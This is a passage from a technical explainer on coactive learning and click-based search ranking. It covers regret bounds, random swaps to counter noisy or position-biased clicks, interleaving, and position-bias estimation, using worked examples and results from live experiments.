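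The proof needs a new feature in every round, while a real system usually has a fixed number, $d$. In 2015, Shivaswamy and Joachims left open whether a better algorithm exists in that case. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives algorithms for users who always reveal the best option. Depending on the algorithm, total regret either grows only with the logarithm of $T$ or stops growing at a level exponential in $d \log d$. The paper also covers users who reveal a better option, but not necessarily the best.

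*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose total shortfall never exceeds a fixed multiple of $d$, however long it runs. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reduced this bound to less than $13\sqrt{d}$ when no feature or weight vector is longer than 1. No algorithm can do better than a multiple of $\sqrt{d}$. AI systems built on Google's Gemini models found both proofs.

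Both results hold even if the user's choice is merely at least as good as the shown object, but the shortfall is then measured against that choice. If feedback is strictly α-informative, dividing the shortfall by $\alpha$ converts it into regret against the best object. The average regret is then below $13\sqrt{d}/(\alpha T)$. This bound falls much faster than the preference perceptron's and drops below it after roughly $41d$ rounds, or about 4,100 rounds with 100 features.

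The improvement is in how fast a system can learn from good corrections. If users sometimes prefer a worse object, Gupta and colleagues' bound gains a term proportional to the total size of those errors. So if users keep making errors at a steady rate, this bound also allows a constant average regret.

### Do real clicks improve a ranking?

To check whether clicks reveal better rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data on 16 students from the Google study. Each student answered ten questions, with an average of 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. For each question, the researchers took the ranking from the student's first query and moved to the top every result the student had clicked while working on that question. Five human assessors had ranked the results by relevance, and the researchers used their judgments to score the old and new rankings, giving more credit for relevant results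 near the top.

The click-derived ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. The score was unchanged on the remaining 30% or so, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Corrections that changed the score therefore improved it about six times out of seven. This held on normal, swapped and reversed pages.

That is good evidence that clicks can correct a mediocre ranking, but weaker evidence about clicks on a single page, because some of the improvement may have come from results that students found with a later query. The check also does not measure $\alpha$, which depends on how good the best possible ranking would have been.

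The larger difficulty is that the study cannot show how accurate corrections are once the system has improved and there is little left to correct, because the researchers made Google's rankings worse for some students but never better. If the ranking shown is already the best possible, no correction can improve it, but a stray click can make it worse. Slack can then be zero only if users never make a harmful correction.

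Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users who sometimes returned random rankings, and regret still fell to zero. But they kept the average correction strictly α-informative, which rules out harmful corrections once the ranking is perfect. Real users are unlikely to stop making errors at that point.

### Two documents and one weight

The following example, which is not from any of these papers, shows what happens if the errors continue. A query has two results, A and B, and A is better. The engine has one weight, which starts at 0. It shows A first if the weight is positive and B first otherwise. A click on the lower result adds 1 to the weight if that result is A and subtracts 1 if it is B. Clicks on the upper result change nothing. Users click the lower result with probability 0.3 when it is A and 0.1 when it is B.

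At first the engine shows B above A, which is the wrong order. After 3.3 displays on average, someone clicks A and the weight rises to 1. The order is now right, but no click can confirm it. Only a click on B can change the weight, and that click comes after 10 displays on average and returns the weight to 0. The cycle then repeats, so the order is right for 10 of every 13.3 displays on average, or 75% of the time, and this share never improves.

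Smaller steps would not help, because the weight would alternate between 0 and a smaller number at the same rate. Adding up the votes over a longer period would not help either. In 1,000 displays, A is the lower result about 250 times and B about 750 times. Each gets about 75 votes, even though users are three times as likely to click the lower result when it is A as when it is B.

The theorem predicts exactly this regret. Take the difference in utility between the two orders as the unit and set $\alpha$ to 0.3:

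| Order shown | Share of displays | Average improvement | Improvement required | Slack | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A | 25% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| A above B | 75% | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average slack is 75% of 0.1, or 0.075. Dividing this by 0.3 gives 0.25, a quarter of the utility gap. The actual regret is the same, because the engine shows the wrong order a quarter of the time. The theorem's second term vanishes over time, but the slack term remains.

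The cause is a fact the proof also relies on. The system shows its highest-scoring object, so $w_t^\top\Delta_t$ is never positive, and a correction can oppose the current weights but never reinforce them. This keeps the weights from growing too fast, but it also means that corrections never reinforce an order that is already correct.

Random errors don't always have this effect. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) studies a learner that guesses a number in each round and is told only whether the guess was too high or too low. If each answer is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin, the expected total error stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. The two-document example doesn't meet this condition, because every click that counts is wrong when A is on top.

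Shivaswamy and Joachims also found lasting regret in simulations where users corrected rankings according to the Yahoo dataset's relevance ratings. This regret had a different cause, namely that no linear model can reproduce those ratings exactly. Users who inspected 25 results instead of 10 caused slightly more regret, because they had more chances to choose a page with a misleadingly high rating.

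### How one click affects other queries

In the two-document example, a bad click spoils the results for one query. A real search engine uses the same weights for all its queries, so a bad click on one can spoil the results for others too.

If someone with a programming problem clicks a forum post listed just below the official manual, the update increases the weight of features the post has more of than the manual, such as informal wording. The search engine may then rank a forum post above a hospital's page for a medical query, even though nobody who typed that query has clicked anything.

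More precisely, suppose the click moves B above A, and that the engine ranks C above D for some other query. The update changes C's lead over D by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\log 2} - \frac{1}{\log 3}\right)(x_B - x_A)^\top(x_C - x_D)$$

If this is negative and larger in size than C's lead, C and D swap places. The risk of a swap is highest for queries where the pages have close scores and differ in the same features as A and B.

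Sharing a weight can also pass errors from a query with unreliable clicks to one with reliable clicks. If we add another equally common query to the example, users might click its better result with probability 0.3 when it is shown below the worse one, but never click the worse result when it is shown below the better one. With its own weight, this query would settle permanently on the right order. If both queries share one weight, a wrong click arrives on 5% of displays while the order is right, and a correct click on 30% of displays while it is wrong. Both queries then have the right order about 86% of the time. This is an improvement for the noisy query, but the clean one now shows the wrong order on about one display in seven.

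An engine cannot avoid the problem by giving each query its own weights, because it would then learn nothing about queries it has not seen.

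## The perturbed perceptron: random swaps inside the learning loop

If a search engine always shows its best guess, it gets no clicks that confirm a correct order, but stray clicks can still undo that order. The perturbed perceptron is a preference perceptron meant to solve this problem. It slightly perturbs each object before showing it, for example by sometimes swapping neighbouring results, and then learns from users' corrections of the perturbed version.

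The idea comes from *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013), in which Raman, Joachims and colleagues showed that earlier coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when feedback is very biased and noisy. They proposed what they describe as the first coactive algorithm that learns robustly under those conditions, and explored how slightly perturbing objects, such as rankings, can stabilise learning. They proved bounds on the algorithm's average regret, and found that it substantially outperformed existing methods on benchmarks and in a user study on a live search engine.

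This account is based on the paper's abstract, which does not give the size of the gains or the number of users in the live study. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the improvement was in the learned rankings, the perturbed rankings that users saw, or both. This matters because swaps can improve the learned order without improving the shown order. The calculations below show how this can happen with a very simple algorithm. They are not from the paper, and its algorithm may work differently.

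### Two documents, with swaps

In the earlier two-document example, users click the lower result with probability 0.3 when it is A, the better document, and 0.1 when it is B. Each such click raises the weight by 1 if it is on A and lowers it by 1 if it is on B. The engine ranks A first when the weight is positive.

Suppose that the engine now swaps the two results with probability $d$ before showing them. When the learned order is right, A is the lower result on a fraction $d$ of displays, and B is the lower result on the rest. The average change in the weight per display, or drift, is therefore

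$$0.3d - 0.1(1-d) = 0.4d - 0.1$$

This is positive only if $d$ is greater than 0.25. In that case, the weight tends to grow, and after some early reversals the learned order stays correct. If $d$ is below 0.25, the weight keeps falling back to zero and the engine keeps losing the correct order.

| Swap probability | Drift when the learned order is right | Drift when it is wrong | Learned order right in the long run | Shown order right in the long run |
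|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | +0.22 | 92% | 75% |
| 0.3 | +0.02 | +0.18 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 100% | 50% |

Learning is slow when the swap probability is just above the threshold. With $d = 0.3$, the engine takes an average of 200 displays to settle permanently on the right order, compared with 20 when $d = 0.5$.

The threshold for the swap probability $d$ depends on the pair. If users click the lower result with probability $a$ when it is the better one and $b$ when it is the worse one, the engine needs $d > b/(a+b)$. The Google study's rates of 23% and 6% would give a threshold of about 0.21, while rates of 12% and 10% would give 0.45. An engine that uses the same swap probability everywhere will learn the easy pairs but may never settle on an order for the close ones, unless that probability is one half, as it is within each pair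 in FairPairs.

### Why the pages users see do not improve

The last column of the table never rises above 75%. Each display with B on top adds 0.3 to the weight on average, and each display with A on top subtracts 0.1, so the weight stays level only when one display in four has B on top. When $d$ is below 0.25, some of the displays with B on top are swaps and the rest occur because the learned order is wrong. When $d$ is above 0.25, nearly all of them are swaps, and there are more than are needed to keep the weight level.

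Changing the swap probability over time does not solve this problem. If the engine swapped half the time for 100 displays, the weight would reach about 10. If it then stopped swapping but kept counting clicks, each display would lower the weight by 0.1 on average, and the weight would be back to zero after about another 100 displays.

Reducing the swaps does help if the engine also stops learning from the pair. Suppose it swaps half the time for 100 displays, keeps whichever order is then ahead, and ignores all later clicks. It will choose the right order almost 99% of the time. Over 1,000 displays, users will see the right order about 94% of the time, compared with 75% without swaps. But the engine will no longer adapt if users' preferences change.

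Users can also benefit when the engine applies what it learns to other queries. Suppose one weight determines the order of results for ten equally common queries, and a positive weight is right for all of them. The engine swaps results on only one of these queries, with $d = 0.3$, and learns only from that query. In the long run, it shows the right order on 70% of displays for that query and on every display for the other nine, or 97% overall. This is a favorable case, because a weight that is right for one query can be wrong for another.

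With more than two results, swaps may have another benefit, because small errors may yield the same total correction as large ones with less regret. Suppose that stray clicks on a perfect ranking reduce its utility by 0.1 on average. When the weights go badly wrong, the engine shows a ranking 10 units worse than the best, and users' corrections recover 1 unit on average. To offset the stray clicks, the engine must show the bad ranking about 9% of the time, for an average regret of 0.91. Now suppose that a deliberate swap lowers utility by only 1 unit and users' corrections recover 0.3. The engine must then show the swapped ranking 25% of the time, but average regret is only 0.25.

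These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how perturbation could improve the pages users see even if the engine never stops swapping. This works only if users correct a larger share of a small error than of a large one. That seems plausible for search results, since a user can easily click the second result but may give up on a page where the good results are far down.

### Weighting clicks by how often each order appears

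The engine can also keep learning from every display if it counts the clicks differently. Inverse propensity weighting divides each observation by the probability of observing it. In the example, when the learned order is right, the engine shows A in the lower position with probability $d$, so a click on A there counts for $1/d$. It shows B in the lower position with probability $1-d$, so a click on B there counts for $1/(1-d)$. The drift becomes

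$$d \cdot \frac{0.3}{d} - (1-d)\cdot\frac{0.1}{1-d} = 0.2$$

The drift is now 0.2 for any swap probability strictly between zero and one, whether the learned order is right or wrong. The threshold of 0.25 no longer applies, so the engine eventually learns the right order however rarely it swaps.

However, the variance is greater. With $d = 0.01$, a click on A in the lower position happens about once in 333 displays and adds 100 to the weight. In the meantime, users click B about 33 times, and each click subtracts slightly more than 1. The weight therefore falls slowly for long periods and then jumps.

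The next table shows how many displays the engine needs before the weight's expected gain is twice its standard deviation, assuming the learned order is right throughout.

| Swap probability | Value of a click on A | Displays needed | Of which with B on top | Shown order right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 76 | 38 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 307 | 31 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3,006 | 30 | 99% |

The number of displays with B on top is nearly the same in each row. An engine that swaps less often still shows nearly as many bad pages before it learns the order, but mostly spreads them over a longer period. Rare swaps are still useful if the engine never stops swapping, because it then shows fewer bad pages after it has learned the order. For a query that people type only a few hundred times, a swap probability of 0.01 would teach the engine very little.

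*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* applies the same kind of correction to unperturbed data. The method divides by the probability that a user looked at each result, which it has to estimate, whereas an engine that makes its own swaps knows its probabilities exactly. The paper proves that the correction gives an unbiased estimate of a ranking's quality as long as users have some chance of seeing every relevant result. In its simulations, variance was a problem when there were few clicks, and a learner that ignored position bias then did better than the corrected one. The researchers reduced the variance by clipping, or raising very small probabilities to a minimum value before dividing by them.

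Clipping can bring the original problem back. In the two-document example with $d = 0.01$, suppose the engine never divides by less than 0.05. A click on A in the lower position then counts for 20 instead of 100, and the drift is $0.06 - 0.1 = -0.04$, so the engine again keeps losing the right order. The drift stays positive only if the minimum is below 0.03.

### A regret bound for perturbed rankings

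The regret proof for the preference perceptron requires $w_t^\top\Delta_t \leq 0$, meaning no correction scores higher than the shown object under the current weights. Random swaps break this condition by design. When the engine swaps A and B and the user clicks A, the correction scores higher than the page the user saw, and the update reinforces the current weights.

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) deals with a similar difficulty. It covers problems where finding the highest-scoring object takes too long, such as planning a short route through many cities. An expert improves the system's route in small steps, and the final version may score higher than the original even under the system's own weights. The paper keeps the old proof by assuming that this does not happen. In practice, the system can satisfy the assumption by learning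 from the last version in the expert's sequence that it scores no higher than its own route. A perturbed engine cannot use this method, because it would discard the corrections that the swaps are meant to produce.

The proof can instead allow some gain in score. Suppose that, in every round, the expected gain is no more than some number $\Omega$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_t^\top\Delta_t\big] \leq \Omega$$

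The expectation is over the engine's random swaps and users' behaviour. The squared length of the weights changes by $2w_t^\top\Delta_t + \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$ in each round, which is now at most $2\Omega + 4R^2$ on average. After $T$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_{T+1}\rVert^2 \leq (4R^2 + 2\Omega)\,T$$

and the expected length is at most the square root of this. The rest of the proof compares the learned weights with the true ones and works for any shown object, so it does not change. With expected slack $\bar{\xi}_t$, the result is

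$$\mathbb{E}[REG_T] \leq \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar{\xi}_t + \frac{\sqrt{4R^2 + 2\Omega}\;\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

The bound is the same as the original except that $\sqrt{4R^2 + 2\Omega}$ replaces $2R$. If $R = 1$, for example, an $\Omega$ of 6 doubles the second term, so the engine needs four times as many rounds to bring that term down to a given level. The regret is measured on the perturbed object the user saw, so it includes the utility lost to the swaps.

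An engine can guarantee that it meets the condition, without knowing how users will behave, by keeping the expected loss of score from its swaps to at most $\Omega$. The learned ranking has the highest score by definition, so a correction can never raise the score by more than the swaps lowered it.

This limits how often the engine can swap each pair. If swapping a pair lowers the ranking's score by $s$, a swap probability of at most $\Omega/s$ keeps the expected loss from that pair within $\Omega$. With several pairs, the total expected loss must stay within $\Omega$. The engine can therefore swap pages with similar scores often, but pages with very different scores only rarely. It can also swap more often further down the page, because swaps there lower the ranking's score less. With the ranking features that Shivaswamy and Joachims used, swapping the fourth and fifth results lowers the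 score by only about an eighth as much as swapping the first and second, if the difference between the two pages' own scores is the same.

A fixed swap probability may not satisfy the condition for long. With $d = 0.3$ in the two-document example, the weight grows by 0.02 per display on average. A swap lowers the score by an amount equal to the weight, so the expected gain from corrections also grows and eventually exceeds any fixed $\Omega$. The bound then no longer implies that its second term vanishes.

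Suppose instead that the engine sets $d$ to $\Omega$ divided by the size of the weight, but never above one half. With $\Omega = 5$, it swaps half the time until the weight reaches 10, then less often as the weight grows. At 20, $d$ is 0.25 and the drift is zero. Above 20, the engine swaps too rarely to sustain the weight, which falls until more frequent swaps push it up again. The weight therefore stays around 20, far enough from zero that the learned order is almost never wrong.

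Even then, users see the right order only 75% of the time, for the reason given earlier. The bound is consistent with this because it still contains the slack term. On the 75% of displays where A is on top, stray clicks on B produce a slack of 0.1, the same as without swaps. The extended bound therefore shows that limited perturbation adds only temporary regret beyond the slack term. To show that perturbation reduces regret, one would also have to show that it reduces the slack, or change how the engine uses the clicks.

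The argument would also apply to objects other than rankings, such as drafts of text scored by a linear model. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) treats users' edits to a language model's text as corrections of this kind.

### Learning from noisy corrections without swaps

A learner does not always need perturbation to cope with noisy feedback. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) studies a learner that proposes a complete ranking in each round. The user either confirms the ranking or points out a mistake. Each response is correct with probability $p$ and may otherwise be deliberately misleading. The learner can find the right ranking with high probability if $p > 1/2$.

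The algorithm gives every possible ranking a likelihood. After each response, it multiplies the likelihood of the rankings that agree with the response by $p$ and that of all the others by $1-p$. It then proposes a ranking in the middle of the candidates, so that whichever mistake the user points out, the rankings that agree with the response hold at most about half the total likelihood. For ten results and error-free responses, it needs at most 21 rounds. The main term in the bound rises to about 115 rounds if three-quarters of responses are correct, and to about 750 if only 60% are.

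One half is a hard limit in this model because an adversary may choose both the correct and the incorrect responses, according to *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (2022), which also covers preferences that change during learning. In contrast, random swaps can work even when users point out few mistakes, because the engine only has to compare how often users click each result when it appears in the same position.

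The two-document example does not meet the requirement. Suppose the engine treats a display with no click on the lower result as confirming the order. When A is on top, users respond correctly 90% of the time, because they click B only 10% of the time. But when B is on top, they click A only 30% of the time, so 70% of responses wrongly confirm the order. Ignoring displays with no click on the lower result does not help either, because every remaining response is wrong when A is on top.

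Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe also apply their framework to clicks, treating each click as a preference for the clicked result over the ones the user skipped. Their guarantee requires more than half of responses to be correct, even when the ranking is already right. A user who is satisfied with the first result must therefore be able to confirm the whole ranking, which an ordinary click does not do.

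Their method has other limitations for a search engine. It learns one ranking of a fixed set of items, so it cannot apply what it learns to new queries. A direct implementation has to track every possible ranking, or 3.6 million rankings for ten results. An efficient shortcut exists when responses are error-free, but Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove, under a standard assumption in computer science, that its sampling step can be intractable when responses contain errors. The algorithm also chooses each proposal to narrow down the candidates, so it does not always show its best guess. The analysis counts the proposals but does not measure how good they are for the user.

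Even without swaps, an engine could make the responses in the two-document example reliable enough by pooling them. Over 100 displays of the same order, users click the lower result about 30 times if it is A and about 10 times if it is B. If the engine treated more than 20 clicks as a sign that the order was wrong, it would be right at least 98% of the time. But it would need the right cutoff in advance for this query, these snippets and this position on the page. With swaps, it needs no cutoff because it can compare the two click rates directly.

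## Experiments on live search engines

Whether swaps work in practice depends on how real people click. Radlinski and Joachims tested FairPairs on their arXiv search engine, which covered about 350,000 academic articles. For about three months, the engine applied FairPairs to the results it showed users, who did not know about the experiment. It logged 44,399 queries from 13,304 IP addresses, and 48,976 clicks.

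### FairPairs with a result that should lose

Radlinski and Joachims wanted to check that the votes favour the better result, but nobody had judged the articles for relevance. They therefore assumed that the fiftieth result is, on average, less relevant than the first few. On every query with more than 50 results, after FairPairs had made its swaps, the engine exchanged the fiftieth result with a random one of the top eight. This produced pairs in which one result was probably much worse than the other and appeared sometimes above it and sometimes below.

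These pairs also let the researchers measure both quantities in the relevance score assumption. For the item relevance score, they kept an ordinary result on top and placed either another ordinary result or the fiftieth result below it. Users clicked the fiftieth significantly less. For the ignored relevance score, they kept an ordinary result in the lower position and varied the one above it. Users clicked the lower result slightly less when the fiftieth was above it. As the proof requires, this effect was much smaller than the first, and it faded quickly further down the page.

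The most direct test compared the same pair of results in both orders. The fiftieth result got fewer clicks in the lower position than the top result it was paired with got there. The difference was significant for each of the first five ranks, but clicks on the two results looked similar for the next three. The engine spread the fiftieth result over eight ranks, so each rank got at most about 5,500 queries, which may be too few to detect the smaller differences lower down.

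The evidence is thinner for neighbouring results, which FairPairs compares in normal use and which are usually much closer in relevance than the first and fiftieth. When the researchers combined the votes between the first and second results with those between the second and third, the higher-ranked result won by a significant margin. The engine's top three results were therefore in the right order on average, across all queries. Ordering two particular documents for one query is much harder. The earlier invented example needed about 2,000 repetitions of the same query, and few queries on a specialised search engine will get that many in three months. A learner would have to combine votes from many queries, using features that their documents share.

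The click rates also exclude queries on which users clicked nothing. Users were less likely to click either result when the fiftieth result was on top of a pair, so more of these pages were probably excluded. The better result was in the lower position on those pages, and excluding pages without clicks raises its measured click rate. The gap between the two orders is therefore probably smaller over all pages, which is the case Theorem 1 describes.

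Radlinski and Joachims's arXiv experiment supports the assumptions behind FairPairs, but it does not show that the votes improve a search engine, because they did not train a ranker on the votes and compare it with the old one. The 2013 live study of the perturbed perceptron did compare learning methods. The arXiv experiment also did not measure how much the changes harmed users. Inserting the fiftieth result was probably worse for users than FairPairs itself, because it moved one of the eight best results to where almost nobody would find it.

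### Interleaving two rankings

A search engine can use interleaving to test whether a newly trained ranker is better. Interleaving merges the results of two rankers into one list and credits each click to one of them. In an A/B test, different people see each ranker's results, so differences between those people add noise. Interleaving reduces this noise because the same person chooses between both rankers' results on the same page.

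The team-draft method works like two captains picking teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker picks first. Each ranker then adds its highest-ranked result that is not yet on the list. Suppose ranker X orders the results A, B, C, D and ranker Y orders them B, E, A, C. Y wins the first toss and X wins the second:

| Place on the page | Result | Ranker that picked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Y |
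| 2 | A | X |
| 3 | C | X |
| 4 | E | Y |

If the user clicks B and E, Y wins this query two clicks to none. If the user clicks B and C, the query is a tie. The engine repeats this over many queries and counts each ranker's wins. The coin tosses give each ranker the first pick equally often, so neither benefits overall from users' tendency to click higher results.

Interleaving needs much less data than an A/B test. According to *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2017), it can be up to 100 times as efficient. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues validated interleaving on a large scale in 2012, with data from Yahoo!, Bing and arXiv.

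More recently, *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports that interleaving was about 50 times faster than A/B testing at the accommodation site Airbnb. In one case, interleaving detected that a change harmed conversion (broadly, how often searches lead to bookings) with one day's data from a fraction of traffic, while an A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion. Across 29 changes that Airbnb tested both ways, the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 92%. Noise in the A/B tests may also explain some of the disagreements, especially for changes with little effect.

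But at least one disagreement seems to reveal a real weakness in interleaving. When a ranker chose results to work well together as a set, interleaving showed a significant loss while the A/B test showed no change in conversion. This makes sense because merging two lists breaks up the set. If a ranker offers one cheap flat, one large house and one hotel room, the merged page may include only two of them, next to results that duplicate them.

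### Reliable outcomes or an undamaged page

Interleaving can also fail when each result stands on its own. Suppose X orders three results A, B, C and Y orders them B, C, A, and only C is relevant. Y is better because it ranks C second, while X ranks it third. In the first round of the team draft, X picks A and Y picks B, whoever goes first. Only C is left, and the next coin toss decides which ranker gets credit for it. Each ranker gets credit for half the clicks on C, so no amount of data will show that Y is better.

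Oosterhuis and de Rijke examined such failures in multileaving, which extends interleaving to more than two rankers. They judged each method by two requirements. A method is considerate if it never shows a result higher than every ranker would have placed it. It has fidelity if its expected outcome is right in two clear cases:

- If clicks do not depend on relevance, it finds no preference between the rankers.
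- If users click relevant results more, and one ranker places every relevant result at least as high as each rival does and at least one of them higher, that ranker wins.

None of the four existing methods examined met both requirements. The team-draft method and two others are considerate but lack fidelity. The fourth, probabilistic multileaving, has fidelity but draws results at random, so it can show any ranking, including very bad ones.

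One of the considerate methods builds its pages as a team draft but scores every ranker by how it orders the results on the page. Suppose one ranker puts A above B and two put B above A. The page then has B above A two-thirds of the time. If users always click the top result, the lone ranker loses twice as often as it wins, even though the clicks don't depend on relevance.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke designed a method that provably meets both requirements. It fills each position on the page by choosing at random among the remaining results that at least one ranker would have placed there or higher. It then treats clicks as preferences between pairs of results, but counts a pair only if neither result was placed before both were eligible. Pairs that meet this condition are equally likely to appear in either order, as in FairPairs. The method gives more weight to pairs that rarely meet the condition.

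In the example with three results, A and B are equally likely to take first place. If B comes first, A and C follow in random order. A click on C alone then counts as a preference for C over A, whatever their order, which favours Y. The method gives this preference double weight because B comes first only half the time. If A comes first, the click favours neither ranker, since the pair of A and C no longer counts and both rankers place B above C. Over many queries, Y wins.

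The researchers tested the method only with simulated clicks on ten public datasets, where it made fewer errors than the earlier methods. A considerate method protects users only from rankings that no ranker would have produced, so a poor ranker's results still get prominent places.

Being considerate also limits what a system can learn. If all the rankers agree on the top three results, a considerate method must show those three in the same order, so it cannot find out whether the order is wrong. With only one ranker, it cannot change the page at all. FairPairs is not considerate, because it sometimes puts the second result first even when the engine's only ranker ranks it second. To test its own ranking, an engine has to accept some damage to the page or use another ranker.

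### Swaps that measure position bias

Random swaps can also measure position bias itself, so that an engine can correct for it in its ordinary logs. The calculation again treats the chance of a click as the chance $p_k$ that a user looks at position $k$, multiplied by the document's relevance. If the engine swaps its first result with the one at position $k$ on randomly chosen queries, the top results that stay and those that move have the same average relevance, $\bar r$. If $c_1$ and $c_k$ are their expected click rates, then

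$$\frac{c_k}{c_1} = \frac{p_k\,\bar r}{p_1\,\bar r} = \frac{p_k}{p_1}$$

Suppose users click the engine's top result on 30% of queries when it is in first place and on 9% when it is in fifth. The ratio is 0.3, so users look at fifth place 30% as often as first. In the ordinary logs, a click in fifth place should therefore count 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as much as a click in first place. These ratios are enough to set the weights, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change which ranking scores best. The engine also does not have to swap the results on half of the queries, because it compares click rates, not totals.

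*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* describes a trial on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the researchers collected clicks on pages where the engine had moved the top result to a random place among the first 21. They estimated that users looked at the least visible of these places about 12% as often as the first. They then trained a ranker on 21 days of ordinary logs, using these estimates to weight the clicks. For comparison, they trained another ranker on the same logs without the weighting.

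They then used interleaving to compare the corrected ranker with each of the others:

| Opponent | Queries won by the corrected ranker | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranker already in use | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| Ranker trained without the correction | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences are significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006). The second is the better measure of what the swaps contributed, because the two rankers differed only in whether their training corrected for position. The corrected ranker won 61% of the queries that were not ties. A week of perturbation therefore led to a ranker that users preferred, which is the kind of evidence the FairPairs experiment lacked. But the trial was small and covered only one search engine.

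The position estimates may also have been somewhat too low for the lower ranks. Because the swap data were noisy, the researchers blended them with ordinary click rates at each position. Ordinary click rates fall at lower ranks partly because the engine puts worse results there, so the blend exaggerates position bias. In the paper's simulations, underestimates did more harm than overestimates. The corrected ranker still won, and more swap data might have improved it further.

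Moving the best result as far as 21st place is hard on users. In this experiment, it landed in 11th place or lower about half the time. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, tried a gentler version on an email search service and a file search service. Clicks are especially valuable there, because outside assessors cannot read people's private documents to judge their relevance. Each experiment swapped only two neighbouring results. Multiplying the ratios then gives the bias at any position relative to the first:

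$$\frac{p_k}{p_1} = \frac{p_2}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_3}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}$$

The researchers also ran experiments that completely shuffled the top three email results or the top five file results. These gave estimates of position bias very similar to those from swapping neighbouring results. Because the swaps used different documents at each step, this similarity supports the assumption that position has about the same effect for different documents.

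To measure the cost to users, Wang and colleagues used mean reciprocal rank, which scores a click in first place as 1, in second place as 1/2, in third place as 1/3, and so on, then takes the average. The table gives the change from normal pages:

| Change to the page | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top three (email) or top five (files) | −13.94% | −31.04% |
| Swap results 1 and 2 | −6.80% | −12.44% |
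| Swap results 2 and 3 | −0.56% | +3.75% |
| Swap results 3 and 4 | +0.20% | +1.09% |
| Swap results 4 and 5 | +0.38% | +0.36% |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. Nearly all the measurable harm from swapping neighbouring results therefore came from moving the top result. An engine cannot leave that swap out, because every estimate relative to first place depends on it. The lower swaps may also do harm that the experiment was too noisy to detect, since a random fluctuation could apparently produce a gain of 3.75%.

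Like the click counts in the Google study, mean reciprocal rank doesn't measure the harm to users who click a worse result because it is on top, since their clicks still score 1.

Gentler swaps need more data because they involve less visible positions, where clicks are scarcer, and because multiplying the ratios combines their errors. If each of four independent ratios has a standard error of 5%, the estimate for fifth place has a standard error of about 10%. Wang and colleagues expected their experiments to take longer than swaps with first place, but did not measure how much traffic each method requires.

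Even swaps with first place can require many queries to produce precise estimates. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* reports another experiment on arXiv search, which collected about 53,000 queries from May to August 2018. For half of them, the engine swapped the first result with the one at a random position among the first 21. That left only about 1,260 queries for each position, so the estimates had wide margins of error. For the other half, the engine showed unaltered results from three different rankers, and the resulting estimates were much more precise.

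One set of position bias estimates may not fit every search. Someone looking for a particular paper may stop at the first result, while someone surveying a field may read the whole page. The engine could measure the bias for each kind of query, but doing so by swapping results would require a separate experiment for each kind and more altered pages.

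## Simulations and recorded logs: can perturbation be reduced or avoided?

FairPairs keeps swapping two results even after thousands of clicks have shown which is better. A search engine could show its users fewer swaps by swapping only while it is unsure which result is better. It might also avoid deliberate swaps altogether by measuring position bias in its existing logs and correcting for it. Most of the evidence on both options comes from simulated users, who click according to rules the researchers chose, and some of the results follow from those rules.

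### Swapping only while the order is uncertain

Li, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *BubbleRank*, describe an algorithm that starts from a ranking the engine already trusts and improves it one neighbouring pair at a time. For each query, BubbleRank follows these steps:

1. It groups neighbouring results into pairs, alternating between the odd and even pairings that FairPairs uses.
2. It swaps each pair with probability one half, but only if the order of that pair is still uncertain.
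3. If the user clicks exactly one result in a pair, that result gains a point over the other.
4. Once one result has a large enough lead, the algorithm puts it on top and stops swapping the pair.

Clicks on the upper result count too. Each result is on top about half the time while the swaps continue, so the advantage of the upper position cancels out.

After $m$ such clicks on a pair, the lead must exceed $2\sqrt{m\log(1/\delta)}$, where the small number $\delta$ controls the risk of a mistake. Li and colleagues analyse $\delta = n^{-4}$ for a run of $n$ queries. With 5 million queries, the lead must exceed about $15.7\sqrt{m}$. A pair needs at least 247 clicks even if they all go to the same result, and about 6,200 if 60% go to the better one.

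This strict margin allows a safety guarantee. With probability at least $1 - K^2/n$ over $n$ queries, a page of $K$ results never shows more than $K/2$ more wrongly ordered pairs than the trusted ranking. For ten results and 5 million queries, that means at most five extra errors among the 45 pairs, with at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever breaking the limit. The guarantee holds because the swaps on any one page can reverse at most $K/2$ pairs, and the permanent changes almost certainly remove errors.

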